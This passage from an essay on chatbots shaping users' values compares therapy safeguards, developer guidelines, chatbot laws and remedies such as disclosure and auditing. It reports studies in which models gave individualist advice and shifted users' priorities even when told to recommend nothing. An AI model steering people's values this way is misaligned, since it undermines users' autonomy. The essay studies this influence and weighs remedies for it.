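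| Referral | Another therapist takes over | A suggestion to call a crisis line or see a professional |
| Complaints | A professional body or licensing board investigates | Feedback to the company, a consumer regulator or a lawsuit |

The safeguards in therapy do not protect strongly against unnoticed influence either. Supervision works only if the therapist brings up the problem. In an earlier Chilean survey that Bascuñán and colleagues cite, 87% of therapists said conflicts between their values and a client's had rarely or never troubled them, while 74% of clients thought such conflicts might cause problems. A client who has come to share her therapist's values is also unlikely to complain about it.

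One advantage of chatbots is that developers can test a model on thousands of invented clients before it talks to a real one, and change it if they find a bias. But chatbots mostly lack an independent body that can discipline the provider, and a person who follows how a user changes over several months.

### What developers promise

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The Model Spec also rules out using the models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

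Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals more directly with the risk that people's views become uniform. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

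These are statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. Both companies' models gave individualist advice in Jeripity Venkata's study, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment they briefly shifted users' priorities even when told to recommend nothing. A model can therefore follow a rule against pushing its opinions and still affect what people care about. Neither company's document sets a limit on how far users' values may shift or commits the company to measuring such shifts.

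### Laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots

Several US states passed laws in 2025 on chatbots and mental health. Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts how they advertise to users.

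Laws regulating companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people, at least in some circumstances, that they are not talking to a human.

None of these five laws addresses a chatbot's influence on its users' values. Mira could know that ChatGPT is not a human or a therapist and still gradually adopt its outlook.

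The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm or are likely to. A chatbot built to talk people out of their religion by deceiving them might be covered if the harm was serious enough. Value drift from ordinary, well-meant conversations probably isn't covered, because nobody is using a manipulative technique and the harm is hard to identify. Lawmakers also have good reason to be cautious, because a law on which values chatbots may convey would give governments a say in what millions of people hear about family, religion and politics.

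### Proposed remedies

**Disclosing a model's values** takes little effort, and developers already do some of it. *Claude’s new constitution*, the announcement of Anthropic's document, argues that publication helps people make informed choices and tell intended behaviour from unintended. But Mira is unlikely to read a long document before asking about her mother, and she would learn from it only the values the company intended, rather than those the model expresses. A short note beside the advice might work better, such as "This model tends to favour personal independence in family conflicts."

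Disclosure may do little to reduce influence. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI's arguments worked about as well when people knew its aim. None of the studies described here tested whether a note about a model's values keeps users' value priorities from shifting. Even if it doesn't, Mira has an interest in knowing the model's values, just as she would want to know that a financial adviser earns a commission.

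**Prompting reflection** means asking users what matters to them before giving advice. The "thinking partner" chatbots in that experiment are the closest test so far, but they started by suggesting what to consider. Mira might be less open to influence if she first wrote down what she cared about and the chatbot worked from her list. This takes time and patience, which people tend to lack late at night. Working from her list could also encourage mirroring and leave her with the priorities she already had.

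**Offering several perspectives** would let Mira see how the decision looks to her brother and mother as well as to herself. It could also counteract one model's tendency to raise the same considerations with everyone. The closest test of this, the comparison of one and two AI assistants, was about writing, not values. The model still chooses which perspectives to include, and longer answers may bury the most important point.

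Presenting both sides can also be dangerous. Suppose Mira writes that her father hits her whenever she mentions moving out, and asks whether a good daughter should put up with it. A chatbot should tell her that the violence is wrong and help her get to safety. It would fail her if it only listed considerations on each side. *Therapy Beyond Good and Evil*, a patient's essay in The New Atlantis, criticizes therapy that treats values as mere personal choices and argues that it fails people who need to hear hard truths.

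The Chilean therapists and clients agreed that a therapist may override a client's autonomy if there is a risk of suicide. They disagreed about clients who were vulnerable but not in such danger. Some thought the therapist should guide these clients more actively, while others thought the therapist should hold back even more because vulnerable clients are easier to influence. Developers face the same choice for a very large number of users, often without knowing how vulnerable each one is. The sensible default is to be direct about serious harm and restrained about other questions of how to live, although people will disagree about where serious harm begins.

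**Letting users choose** a chatbot's values would make its influence more open and let them consent to it. Leah could ask for advice that takes her faith for granted, and Tom could ask for advice that challenges his politics. But people may mostly choose chatbots that agree with them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants tended to. The settings may also work poorly, as naming the user's country did for survey questions. Choice would help keep users' values diverse, but it could make each user more set in their views.

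**Auditing effects on users** is the only one of these remedies that would show whether the others work. Most audits so far have examined what models express, which is easier to measure but doesn't show how it affects users. A company could run the six-month trial outlined earlier with its own consenting users. The trial would produce a lot of sensitive data, so an independent body should probably hold the answers and publish the results. The company would also need to announce in advance how large a shift would count as a problem, because if it decided afterwards, it could describe any shift as personal growth.
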